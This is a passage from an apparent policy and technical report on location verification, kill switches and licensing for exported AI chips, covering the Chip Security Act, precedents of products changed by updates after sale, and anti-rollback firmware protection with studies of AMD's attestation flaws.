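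The clause also deals mainly with disablement, so it gives foreign buyers weaker protection against surveillance, the other abuse they fear. A chip that reports its location every hour, or records what its owner trains, works as well as before. The clause would cover such a function only if it meaningfully undermined cybersecurity, and Commerce would probably argue that a well-encrypted report did not.

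Under the Act, a chip would still accept a firmware image containing a shutdown function if it were signed with the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer might sign it by choice or under a court order, or a thief might sign it with a stolen key. Congress can also repeal or override the clause with an ordinary law.

Still, the clause has some value. An administration that wanted kill switches would have to find other legal authority or return to Congress, and foreign buyers would probably hear of it either way. That protects buyers from a gradual expansion of this mandate, but much less from a secret order or a law that Congress rushes through in a crisis.

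### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, announced in November 2026 that he would propose a stricter law the following year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act would only reveal where chips are and would provide no way to turn off those that smugglers had diverted.

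Foster has had this idea since at least 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that he wanted chips to report their location and to stop booting if they lacked a proper export licence. He left the details of the boot restriction for discussion with chip makers. The location requirement went into the Act, and the licensing requirement became the following year's proposal.

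The Act's kill-switch clause would not block Foster's bill, since a new statute can require what an earlier one did not. The Act might even make licensing easier, because anyone issuing licences needs to know which chips exist, who holds them and how to recognise a genuine one. A location mechanism with signed replies, together with Commerce's record of chips and end users, would provide most of this information. If Congress applied the licensing duty to chips already sold, manufacturers could try to meet it with a firmware update, as in Petrie's design for offline licences. If the duty applied only to new chips, they could build the licence check into hardware.

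For a foreign buyer, this is the clearest sign so far that a location mandate could grow into a disabling one. However, it is one member of Congress's plan, and he announced it publicly well before it could affect any chip. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that Foster's party won both chambers in the November elections, which may improve the plan's chances, but many bills the majority sympathizes with never pass. Buyers would have time to object, look for other suppliers or plan to stay on older firmware, which they would not have if a routine update added a hidden function.

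### Objections from industry and supporters' replies

The industry has argued that chip tracking may not work and that it would be dangerous. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae contrasts this with Foster's account, first given to MIT Technology Review, of private technical talks with Nvidia. He said the company's representatives told him that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

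Other evidence supports the lawmakers on basic feasibility. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes how the timed challenges that Avellar and Grunewald proposed were successfully demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. But Alphabet has no reason to falsify its chips' locations, and a system that works well for tracking inventory could fail against a smuggler, who would try to extract a chip's key or relay its replies.

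The security objection matters more for later updates. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the 2025 bill's mechanisms could open new ways to attack chips. It interpreted the bill's study of modified functionality as covering deliberate loss of performance or a kill switch. That was a fair reading of the May 2025 text. The June amendment partly addresses the objection by dropping that item and directing Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk.

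Supporters reply that a location check need not weaken a chip. Software experts agree, according to Nellis and Martina's December 2025 Reuters report, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. This seems right for a narrow check. The H100 can already identify itself with a signed statement, and answering a timed challenge adds little that an attacker could use if the code is simple and someone reviews it. That argument does not cover mechanisms that Commerce has yet to choose. Nobody can assess the security of an enhancement that it might require in 2031, and each enhancement would add code to a part of the system where a flaw can be especially damaging.

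Trade groups also object that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and give Chinese competitors more of the world market, according to Hindustan Times. The June amendment partly addresses this by requiring Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. Commerce could also waive requirements that placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A waiver would lift manufacturers' legal duty to include a function but would not remove the function from chips that already had it.

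### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

Nvidia has introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. The software reads telemetry (measurements the GPUs produce about their own state) and sends it to Nvidia. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it said the purpose was to monitor "fleet health, integrity and inventory", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The company planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than earlier generations. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but took no position on whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae.

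Nvidia also promised that the tool gave the company no means of controlling customers' machines from a distance, and described the telemetry as "read only", meaning that Nvidia's servers could not write data back to the chip. The company claimed more broadly that no feature in its GPUs let Nvidia or any remote actor disable them.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. Eastland identifies them as neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so the requirement seems to leave out the largest cloud companies. The location data would be available for US government audits. Pressure on Nvidia had risen sharply that month. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned within two weeks, after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under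 US investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the server, beside or above the driver, and is not firmware. A customer that removed it would stop sending reports and presumably break its agreement with Nvidia, but Nvidia says it could not shut the chips down in response. The assurance that telemetry is read-only applies only to this program. Firmware updates are delivered separately, and installing one writes new code to the board or the chip.

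Even so, this is a case of a monitoring function whose terms changed after its release. In less than a year, a service that Nvidia had presented as a convenience for data-centre operators became a requirement for some of them, and a foreign government was one of the beneficiaries. Nvidia made this change before Congress had passed the Act. Its foreign customers had only their bargaining power to protect them, and a smaller cloud company that depends on Nvidia chips may have very little.

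Nvidia's claim that its GPUs have no kill switch has a similar limit. It may be entirely accurate, but it describes only the GPUs as they were when Nvidia made the statement. If Nvidia later signed firmware with a licence check like Petrie's, a GPU with no kill switch in 2025 would have something very like one after the update. Nvidia opposes mandatory kill switches, and the commercial cost of adding one would be high, so the risk comes mainly from what a government might compel the company to do.

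### China's question about the H20

China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to ask about possible tracking functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nellis and Martina connect the summons to American calls for location verification, and report that the regulator asked whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features. Nvidia strongly denied that they did, and argued against such functions in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

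No published test seems to show a backdoor in the H20. The Chinese government may simply have asked whether Nvidia had already added tracking to exported chips because American politicians were discussing it, which would fit the timing. Chinese officials also had a motive to raise doubts about American hardware, because China is trying to build its own AI chip industry. A backdoor could still exist without public evidence, but China's questions do not make one more likely.

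Nvidia's denial is also hard to check because its GPU firmware is closed. An outside laboratory could monitor an H20 for unexpected network traffic or test its responses to unusual commands. Finding nothing would be some evidence for the denial, but a function triggered by a secret signal might stay inactive throughout the test.

Even a perfect inspection would cover only the firmware installed at the time. The regulator's concern about what Washington could do with the chip also depends on later updates, and the public evidence on those is much firmer. Nvidia designs its data-centre GPUs to accept firmware that it has signed, it is subject to US law, and members of Congress have openly discussed tracking and disabling chips. A Chinese buyer could therefore believe Nvidia's denial and still worry about a later update.

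China is no longer the main market where Nvidia has to answer this worry. Eastland reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The Act would apply to covered chips in any foreign country, and Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. According to The Standard, Commerce announced limits on advanced chip exports to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on 17 November 2026. Governments there may soon have to decide whether to accept chips whose functions the United States can extend later.

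## Past cases of products changed by an update after sale

Buyers can look to other products for examples of how a manufacturer or a state might use an update channel. The closest precedent comes from Nvidia itself. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, so Nvidia decided to make one new model worse at mining.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

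A graphics card mines cryptocurrency by computing hashes, so its hash rate determines how much it earns. On 18 February 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on Nvidia's blog, announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would recognise the algorithm used to mine Ethereum and cut the card's hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time.

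Nvidia signed the drivers and the card's BIOS, its start-up firmware, and relied on signature checks to stop miners from removing the RTX 3060's mining limit. A company spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, described a "secure handshake" between driver, silicon and BIOS. Buyers could not avoid the limit by keeping an old driver, because every driver that supported the card at launch contained it. Nvidia did not limit earlier models. PC Gamer remarked in *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* that slowing cards people had bought for mining would have been "bad form" and might have had legal repercussions.

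The limit stayed intact for less than a month. In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and people who test early versions of Windows. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that part of the limiting code was missing. The hardware news sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase tried the driver and found that the card mined Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia told the press that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

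By then, copies were circulating. The driver had Nvidia's genuine signature and no expiry date, so the cards would keep accepting it. The damage was partly contained because other checks still worked, including one for the narrow motherboard connections typical of mining rigs, and because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia's fix covered only future cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. That driver came out after the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several driver branches in parallel. A check that compared only version numbers would therefore have treated 470.05 as the newer driver. Smith's educated guess was that Nvidia had blown one or two fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older BIOS versions,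 and that the new BIOS then rejected older drivers.

Nvidia did not label the revised RTX 3060 cards, so buyers could not tell them from the old ones. It was more open when it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models that had originally gone on sale without one. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the box and in shop listings.

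Miners kept looking for ways around Nvidia's hash-rate limit. In May 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash claimed it could fully remove the limit on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). That October, after Ethereum had switched to a system that does not need mining, Nvidia apparently dropped the limit itself. The evidence for this is thin. Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (2022) relies on a Reddit user who tested the new driver and whose card ran at double its usual hash rate. Nvidia's release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

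The accident in March is the most instructive part for AI chips. Nvidia released the wrong build, a mistake unrelated to the difficulty of recognising workloads, which Petrie's licence check avoids. If a manufacturer made the same mistake with licensing firmware, every chip able to load that image could run without a licence once its operator found a copy. A state issuing licences would therefore depend on the manufacturer's release procedures as well as the chip's security.

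If the test was right, the October driver is more relevant to foreign buyers, because Nvidia used it to change the capabilities of cards already in use without telling their owners. Those owners benefited, but a manufacturer could add a restriction the same way.

### Sony and the PlayStation 3

Unlike Nvidia, Sony removed a function from machines that people already owned. The PlayStation 3, introduced in 2006, had an "Other OS" option that let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. Sony left the option out of a slimmer model in 2009 but assured owners of older consoles that they would keep it, according to the background in a later court ruling. On 28 March 2010, Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that the next release, due on 1 April, would disable the option because of "security concerns". Owners later alleged that Sony's real motive was to save money.

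Sony controlled the console's official firmware and did not need anyone else's approval to change it. Owners could decline the update, but they would no longer be able to:

- sign in to the PlayStation Network, which they needed for online play;
- play games or Blu-ray discs that required version 3.21 or later;
- watch copy-protected videos stored on a media server;
- use any later improvements to the firmware.

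Those who accepted the update lost access to the files they had stored under Linux unless they backed them up first.

Owners filed seven class actions between April and June 2010, which the court combined. Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California dismissed them in December 2011 (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2011). He reasoned that anyone who declined the update still had a console that could play games from discs or run Linux, and that Sony had no duty to keep its online network open to them. He wrote that the choice might have been difficult, "but it was still a choice". He cited a US Air Force laboratory that used PlayStations as computers. The laboratory planned to keep using the ones it had, and complained only that broken ones would be hard to replace.

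On appeal, the Ninth Circuit partly disagreed and revived the claims that Sony had misled consumers (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2014). It found that the owners had adequately alleged that they paid extra for a machine that offered both Linux and the network, and that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because declining the update meant losing the network. The court had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Sony had misled anyone.

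The owners lost on other points. The judges rejected the warranty claims, noting that Sony's terms warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". They also rejected a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the owners had installed the update voluntarily.

Sony settled without admitting wrongdoing. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, dated 8 June 2018, approved a fund of $3.75 million, including $1.25 million for the owners' lawyers. It took owners eight years to get this approval. Courthouse News, citing court filings, reports US sales of ten million consoles. The whole fund came to less than 40 cents per console, although the sales figure may include later models that the settlement did not cover.

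In August 2025, Nvidia argued against mandatory kill switches by saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Sony case makes that distinction look weaker, because Sony's update was optional too, but PlayStation owners who declined it lost online games. An AI company that declined new firmware could lose security patches and support for new software, which would hurt it far more. A data centre with no outside connections might, like the Air Force, be able to stay on old firmware until it needed replacement chips. It would not have that choice if chips stopped working without regular updates, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

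The ruling on the hacking law could also matter to operators of AI chips. Since operators install firmware themselves, a manufacturer could argue that they had accepted any update that harmed them. But Sony had announced what its update would do, and Seeborg noted that the owners did not claim otherwise, so a court might well treat a hidden function differently. The appeal ruling is also not binding precedent.

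### The order to Apple, and Britain's secret notice

In February 2016, the US government tried to make Apple write software against its will, whereas Nvidia and Sony had changed their products for their own reasons. A federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. The phone slowed down repeated guesses at the passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI wanted a version of the phone's software without those protections. It needed Apple's help because the phone would load only software signed with Apple's key.

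The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. Apple objected that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company break its own security. It also argued that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech, and that investigators would soon demand the same help with many other phones.

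Prosecutors replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and make it work only on this one phone. This was technically reasonable, because a manufacturer can tie a signature to a single device. But it did not address Apple's worry about later orders, which would need only another signature.

The phone's user was dead, and its legal owner, the county that had employed him, had consented to the search. Apple contested the order in public, but no appeal court ruled on it. In late March, the government told the court that it had got into the phone with outside help and no longer needed Apple. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drug case a few weeks earlier, and prosecutors dropped that request too after someone gave them the passcode.

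The dispute therefore left open whether an American court can use the Act to make a chip manufacturer write and sign firmware, but it did show that the government was willing to seek such an order. An order for AI chips could rest on a different law, and export controls might give the government more leverage over a chip manufacturer than it had over Apple.

According to press reports in February 2025, the British government had secretly used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to demand that Apple provide access to encrypted cloud backups. The law generally forbids a company to reveal such a notice, so the public learned about it from a leak. Later that month, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

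The American order covered one phone and specified the software the FBI wanted. The British notice reportedly required a lasting ability to read users' backups. Because it mainly concerned data on Apple's servers, it is a less exact parallel to signed firmware, but it may worry foreign operators more. A chip manufacturer under a similar notice could not warn its customers and might not be able to explain why it had withdrawn a security feature.

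### Tractors locked from abroad

The best-known example involving equipment already in another country is a case of farm machinery taken in Ukraine. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken John Deere machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled as far as Chechnya, where the people who had them found that the machines had been locked remotely. The account came from an unnamed local source and did not establish whose key authorised the lock or whether the people holding the machines eventually got around it.

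Supporters of chip licensing could find this somewhat encouraging, because the lock worked against thieves much as an expired licence would work against smugglers. The dealer presumably welcomed the lock, but a foreign buyer would notice that the same function could disable a machine its owner had paid for. The lock was probably also the kind of dormant function that no update safeguard would catch.

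### SolarWinds and the valid signature

In 2020, intruders put their own code into a routine update of Orion, a SolarWinds product that large organisations used to monitor their networks, without the company's cooperation. They got into the system that compiled Orion. When a build started, their program replaced one source file with an altered version, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key and sent it to customers as a normal update.

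Customers could decline the update but had no reason to. About 18,000 of them received an affected version between March and June 2020, though the intruders broke into far fewer. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, which made the update look harmless. The security company FireEye discovered the code in December while investigating a break-in to its own network. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

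Secure boot would have accepted such an image, and keeping the signing key in a hardware security module would not have helped, because the intruders did not need to steal the key. Reviewers who read SolarWinds' stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the altered file existed only during the build. A reproducible build, in which outsiders compile the published source and compare the result with the release, could have exposed the difference. A state other than the one that issued the mandate could also misuse an AI chip's update channel, and the manufacturer might not know.

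### Which abuses come to light

These cases became public in different ways. Sony announced its change, and anyone with an RTX 3060 could measure its hash rate. The American dispute took place in open court, and the British one became public through a leak. The SolarWinds code went unnoticed for months, and might have stayed hidden longer if the intruders had not broken into a company that investigates break-ins.

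A buyer cannot estimate how often companies or states misuse updates from the few known cases, because nobody knows how many they kept secret. The known cases also probably overrepresent changes that users notice, such as a machine that stops working, compared with covert surveillance.

In these cases, companies have removed functions after sale, governments have pressed a vendor to weaken its own product, and intruders have used a vendor's genuine signature. A state that wanted to misuse AI-chip firmware would be combining methods that others have already tried separately. None of the cases involves a state disabling AI chips or spying through their firmware, and they cannot show whether any state has done so.

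## Anti-rollback protection and the tests of it

Like NVIDIA's withdrawn mining driver, a signed firmware image with a security flaw stays usable for anyone who has a copy. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, records that the hacking group BlackTech exploited this by downgrading firmware to bring back old vulnerabilities, then moved from companies' smaller foreign subsidiaries to their headquarters.

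Anti-rollback protection adds a second condition to secure boot. The chip stores a minimum *c*, and each image *m* carries a security version number *v*. The chip accepts the image only if

Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*) succeeds and *v* ≥ *c*.

The minimum can rise but never fall, so engineers often call the mechanism a ratchet. The number *v* has to be in the signed part of the image, because otherwise an operator could relabel old firmware as new. It is usually separate from the release number that customers see. A manufacturer raises *v* only to block older images, so several releases can share one value. Keeping the two numbers separate also avoids the confusion over release numbers that NVIDIA had with its mining drivers.

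### Fuses, counters and how often the minimum can rise

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of the manual for its DRIVE chips for cars, describes in unusual detail how a manufacturer implements this. The chips store the minimum in fuses, which can't be reset once blown. This rules out ordinary binary counting after sale, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean resetting two fuses. Instead, the chip counts blown fuses, so going from 3 to 4 means blowing one more. NVIDIA also sets a second number at the factory, which it can store in ordinary binary because it writes it only once. The chip adds the two numbers to get *c*.

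NVIDIA provides 7 factory bits and 32 field bits for the first program that the boot code loads. The factory can therefore start the counter anywhere from 0 to 127, but nobody can raise it more than 32 times after sale. Some smaller control processors on the same chip have only 16 field bits each.

Sixteen steps could be too few for some governance proposals. If chips needed new firmware every three months, as Petrie and colleagues proposed, and each update raised the minimum firmware version, 16 fuses would last four years. After that, the manufacturer could still publish fixes but could no longer use those fuses to block older versions. The equivalent figures for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs do not seem to be public.

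A security chip with its own protected memory could keep an ordinary counter with far more steps, but the protection would then depend on that chip and its connection to the accelerator. Fuses can also be programmed after sale. NVIDIA already programs them in some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, to permanently disable faulty memory channels. That repair changes the measurements in the GPU's attestation report, and NVIDIA had to warn customers that the resulting attestation failures did not indicate a security problem.

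The program that loads an image can check its version more reliably than the image can check its own, because an old image may lack the check or have a flaw that affects it. In the DRIVE design, the loader usually checks the version before the image runs, and some images also check themselves. For one group of control processors, however, the manual describes only a self-check and lists the loader's check as still to be determined.

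### Who raises the minimum, and when

MITRE's *MID-030*, the catalogue's advice on rollback protection, compares two policies. Under the first, the chip raises *c* automatically as soon as a newer image has started successfully. This leaves attackers no time to restore the old version, but the user can't go back either if the new image is faulty. Under the second, the chip raises *c* only when an authorised management service sends a signed message. Users can test the new firmware first, but attackers can still exploit the old flaw while they do. Someone who blocks the message could also stop the device from entering service.

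Raising *c* too far is another danger. If an attacker set it above the number of every existing image, the chip would refuse all of them. Anyone who can raise *c* on a chip under a government mandate can therefore also disable the chip, at least until the manufacturer signs an image with a higher number. Given the risks of rollback protection, MITRE advises designers to consider whether it suits their product.

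NVIDIA's DRIVE chips have several defences against such accidents and attacks. The boot software raises the minimum only if the device's maker has opted in by blowing a dedicated fuse. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because only software checks the opt-in. The boot software also checks the voltage and temperature before blowing more fuses. If the device holds two copies of the firmware, the software raises *c* only to the lower of their version numbers, so the backup still works. In chips set to a secure mode, it then locks the fuses before the operating system starts.

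NIST, the US standards agency, recommends rollback protection for computer firmware, including GPU firmware. The 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, finalised in May 2018, requires an update mechanism to be able to block unauthorised rollback to an earlier authentic version with a security weakness. The draft allows authorised rollback, since restoring an older version may be the only way to fix a failed update. The industry scheme PSA Certified takes the same position.

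NIST distinguishes between authenticating an update, which normally depends on the manufacturer, and authorising it, which normally depends on the owner. This suits a company defending its servers against hackers, but a treaty verifier or an export regulator wants to restrain the owner. NIST's draft also lets a device accept older firmware from an administrator who proves that they are physically present, for example by pressing a button. An operator's own staff can always do that, so a governance-enabled accelerator with this exception would lose most of its anti-rollback protection.

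### The same ratchet on a treaty check and on spying

Suppose version 6 of a chip's firmware has a security flaw. Version 7 fixes the flaw but also reports the operator's workloads to an outside party. The table shows what an operator who has installed version 7 can still do.

| Stored minimum | Images the chip accepts | If the reporting is an agreed treaty check | If the reporting is covert surveillance |
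|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 6 | 6 and 7 | The operator can return to 6 and stop reporting, or exploit the flaw | The operator can escape the surveillance, but only by accepting the flaw |
| *c* = 7 | 7 only | The operator can do neither | The operator can escape only by turning the chip off |

The second row shows why a verifier wants anti-rollback protection. Petrie wants operators to raise the minimum when they first install licensing firmware, and manufacturers to raise it in the factory for new chips. He also wants each chip to attest its value of *c*, because a chip that reports version 7 today could run version 6 tomorrow if nobody raised the minimum. The same row is a problem for the victim of an abusive update, because the chip compares only the numbers, which are the same whatever the reporting is for.

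The operator has the most freedom before installing version 7. It can refuse the update, but its chips then keep the flaw, and a published fix often helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. It could also install the update on a few chips and watch their network traffic before updating the rest. The test chips could go back to the old version if the minimum version is raised only on command, but not if it rises automatically. The delay in raising it, which MITRE lists as a weakness, is useful to an operator worried about the manufacturer. But a short trial may miss code that stays inactive at first, as the code in SolarWinds' updates did.

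The ratchet does not limit the manufacturer in this way. MITRE notes that a vendor can return to old code by repackaging it under a new number. If the issuing state ordered the manufacturer to sign the flawed version 6 again as version 8, every chip would accept it as the newest firmware.

### Making the ratchet less one-sided

One remedy is to give each image two separate version numbers, (*f*, *g*), where *f* counts security fixes and *g* counts added functions. The manufacturer would publish (7, 6), which contains only the fix, and (7, 7), which also contains the reporting. Every chip would enforce a minimum for *f*, but only chips covered by a treaty would enforce one for *g*. An operator outside the treaty could then repair the flaw without accepting the reporting.

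The manufacturer would have to build and test more images, because each security fix could need up to 2ⁿ versions if there were *n* independent optional functions. Someone would also have to check that (7, 6) contained no reporting, because the manufacturer chooses the numbers. A minimum for *g* stored in fuses would remain in force even if the treaty ended, because fuses can't be reset, so the minimum would need to be kept in protected memory that an authorised party could reset.

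NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its DGX B200 system states that operators cannot update the GPU firmware alone and must update every component of the GPU tray together. An operator who wants to fix one component therefore also receives any changes to the others.

Another remedy is to require a joint decision to raise *c*. The manufacturer could release version 7 as usual, but the chip would raise its minimum only on a command signed by at least *k* of *n* approvers, who could first inspect and test the update. Meanwhile, the flaw in version 6 would remain exploitable, and a state could delay its signature to gain an advantage. Operators would also need a way to recover if someone blocked the command. The DRIVE opt-in fuse is a very simple form of such consent, but the device maker gives it only once, and it covers all later increases.

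A joint rule would also need protection from ordinary updates. Petrie and Aarne allow that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If the manufacturer could make such a change alone, it could remove the joint rule in the next release.

Reissuing older code is simpler. After finding the covert reporting, the manufacturer could take version 6, add the security fix and publish the result as version 8, which chips with *c* = 7 would accept. The fix might need adapting to the older code, which might also fail to read data saved by version 7. NVIDIA describes a similar incompatibility in the DGX B200's graphics boot firmware, where an update across several versions can fail because the data structures have changed. The main difficulty, though, is that the operator can't reissue anything without a signature from the manufacturer, whose update caused the problem.

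The remaining remedy lets the operator return to older firmware but not hide the rollback. Each firmware version gets its own attestation key, so a chip running version 6 cannot sign a statement as version 7. A treaty verifier would notice the rollback, and the victim of an abusive update could still undo it. The operator might still be penalised if the issuing state refused licences to chips on old firmware. Version-specific attestation keys became important after a study of AMD's server processors.

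### The 2019 study of AMD's attestation

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the hosting company cannot read it. A small security processor inside the chip holds the keys and proves to the customer that the protection is on. Like a treaty verifier, the customer depends on a distant chip held by someone it does not trust.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, tested this proof on AMD's EPYC Naples processors. AMD had already fixed a flaw in how the security processor checked signatures, but the chip accepted every firmware version that AMD had signed, so the researchers could return to one with the flaw. They then extracted the private keys that identified three processors as genuine.

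An attacker had to be able to install firmware on one SEV machine. Depending on the motherboard, this could require physical access or be done remotely. The researchers concluded that the whole Naples series was affected. They examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked the key behind the vulnerable versions, although other researchers had reported flaws in mid-2018.

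Machines with the latest firmware were still at risk because each identity key stayed valid for the life of its processor. A cloud company could extract a key from one old machine and use it to claim that SEV was protecting a customer's data when SEV was not present. An attacker could also pose as a legitimate destination for a virtual machine migrating from a fully patched server and read the memory that the server sent. The customer could not tell which firmware a machine was running.

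AMD told the researchers that it could change a fuse setting to revoke the firmware key, which would have blocked the old versions. But revoking that key would not have invalidated identity keys that attackers had already extracted. An AI chip manufacturer would have the same problem if it introduced a ratchet only after someone had used a flaw to steal keys.

Buhren and colleagues therefore proposed deriving the identity key from the firmware versions as well as from the chip's fused secret *S*. If *p* is the version of the security processor's operating system and *q* is the version of the SEV firmware, the chip would calculate:

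1. *S*₁ = KDF(*p*, *S*)
2. *S*₂ = KDF(*q*, *S*₁)
3. identity key = KDF(*S*₂)

A key derivation function (KDF) produces a new secret from its inputs without revealing them. Only the permanent boot code can read *S*. The operating system receives *S*₁, and the SEV firmware receives *S*₂. Flawed firmware could still leak its own key, but it never receives what it needs to calculate the key for a newer version. A customer who required the fixed version would reject a key from the old one.

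This would make the boot code more complicated, and AMD could never repair a mistake in it. AMD's server would also have to issue certificates for many combinations of versions, and customers would have to decide which to accept. The design also depends on the newest firmware having no flaw that would leak the key.

AMD adopted a similar idea in SEV-SNP, a later form of SEV released in 2021. Its "versioned chip endorsement key" depends on the chip's secrets and on the versions of several components. AMD also lets the host install firmware provisionally and commit to it later. Until then, the host can roll back, and an attestation report shows both the current and the committed version. This is close to raising the minimum version on command, except that the host decides when to commit, and under a treaty the host would be the wrong party to decide.

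Version-bound keys did not stop attacks on the hardware itself. Later in 2021, Buhren and three other researchers with physical access to AMD processors extracted the underlying secrets and calculated valid keys for any firmware version. Raising the version number could not fix this in chips AMD had already sold. For an agreement between rival states, this result may matter more than the 2019 one, because a state could study its own chips in a laboratory for as long as it liked.

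The H100 derives its attestation key from firmware hashes instead of version numbers. This means a verifier cannot simply accept everything from version 7 upwards, but it also prevents the manufacturer from presenting two different images as version 7.

### Google's 2025 finding about AMD microcode

The ratchet depends on the signature check as well as the version number. In September 2024, Google's security researchers reported a flaw in how AMD's processors checked microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025. The signature check relied on an insecure hash function, so the researchers could make microcode that the processors accepted even though AMD had never signed it. Someone who can forge an image can also choose its version number, so any value of *c* that allowed genuine updates would also have allowed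 forged ones.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed administrator rights on the host but no physical access. Every cloud company has those rights on its own servers, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from that company. AMD's notice first covered four generations of its Zen processors and later added the fifth. Google demonstrated the flaw by releasing microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Forged microcode disappeared when the machine lost power, but an attacker could load it again.

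AMD repaired the check with new microcode, distributed through updates to the server's start-up firmware. Some machines also needed new SEV firmware so that customers could confirm through attestation that the fix was installed. Buhren and colleagues had argued in 2019 that customers should have this ability. Rollback protection and attestation support each other here, because a cloud company that wanted to exploit the flaw would try to leave the old microcode in place.

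The server maker MiTAC Computing lists a further flaw, from 2025, in how AMD's security processor set up memory protection for SEV-SNP. A malicious host could have used it to tamper with a virtual machine's memory, and AMD released mitigations. If each such flaw requires a new minimum version, a chip with only a few fuse steps could run out of them sooner than its designers expected.

These tests found failures in particular products. The 2019 study is, if anything, evidence for the ratchet, because the researchers could undo AMD's fix only in the absence of one. Google's finding shows that a version check gives no protection if the signature check is broken. At least one ratchet has also been defeated directly. MITRE records that in 2021 Positive Technologies, a security company, found flaws in a Diebold Nixdorf cash-machine component that let attackers bypass its rollback protection. None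 of this shows that the rule *v* ≥ *c* is unsound, and a test that found no flaw would not prove that a chip implemented it correctly.

### What NVIDIA and AMD document for accelerators

For current accelerators, the public evidence consists mostly of manuals. The H100 product brief that Petrie relied on also mentions key revocation, but does not explain who raises the minimum version or how many steps there are. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support a return to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its confidential-computing features with version 1.8.0 or later. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong.

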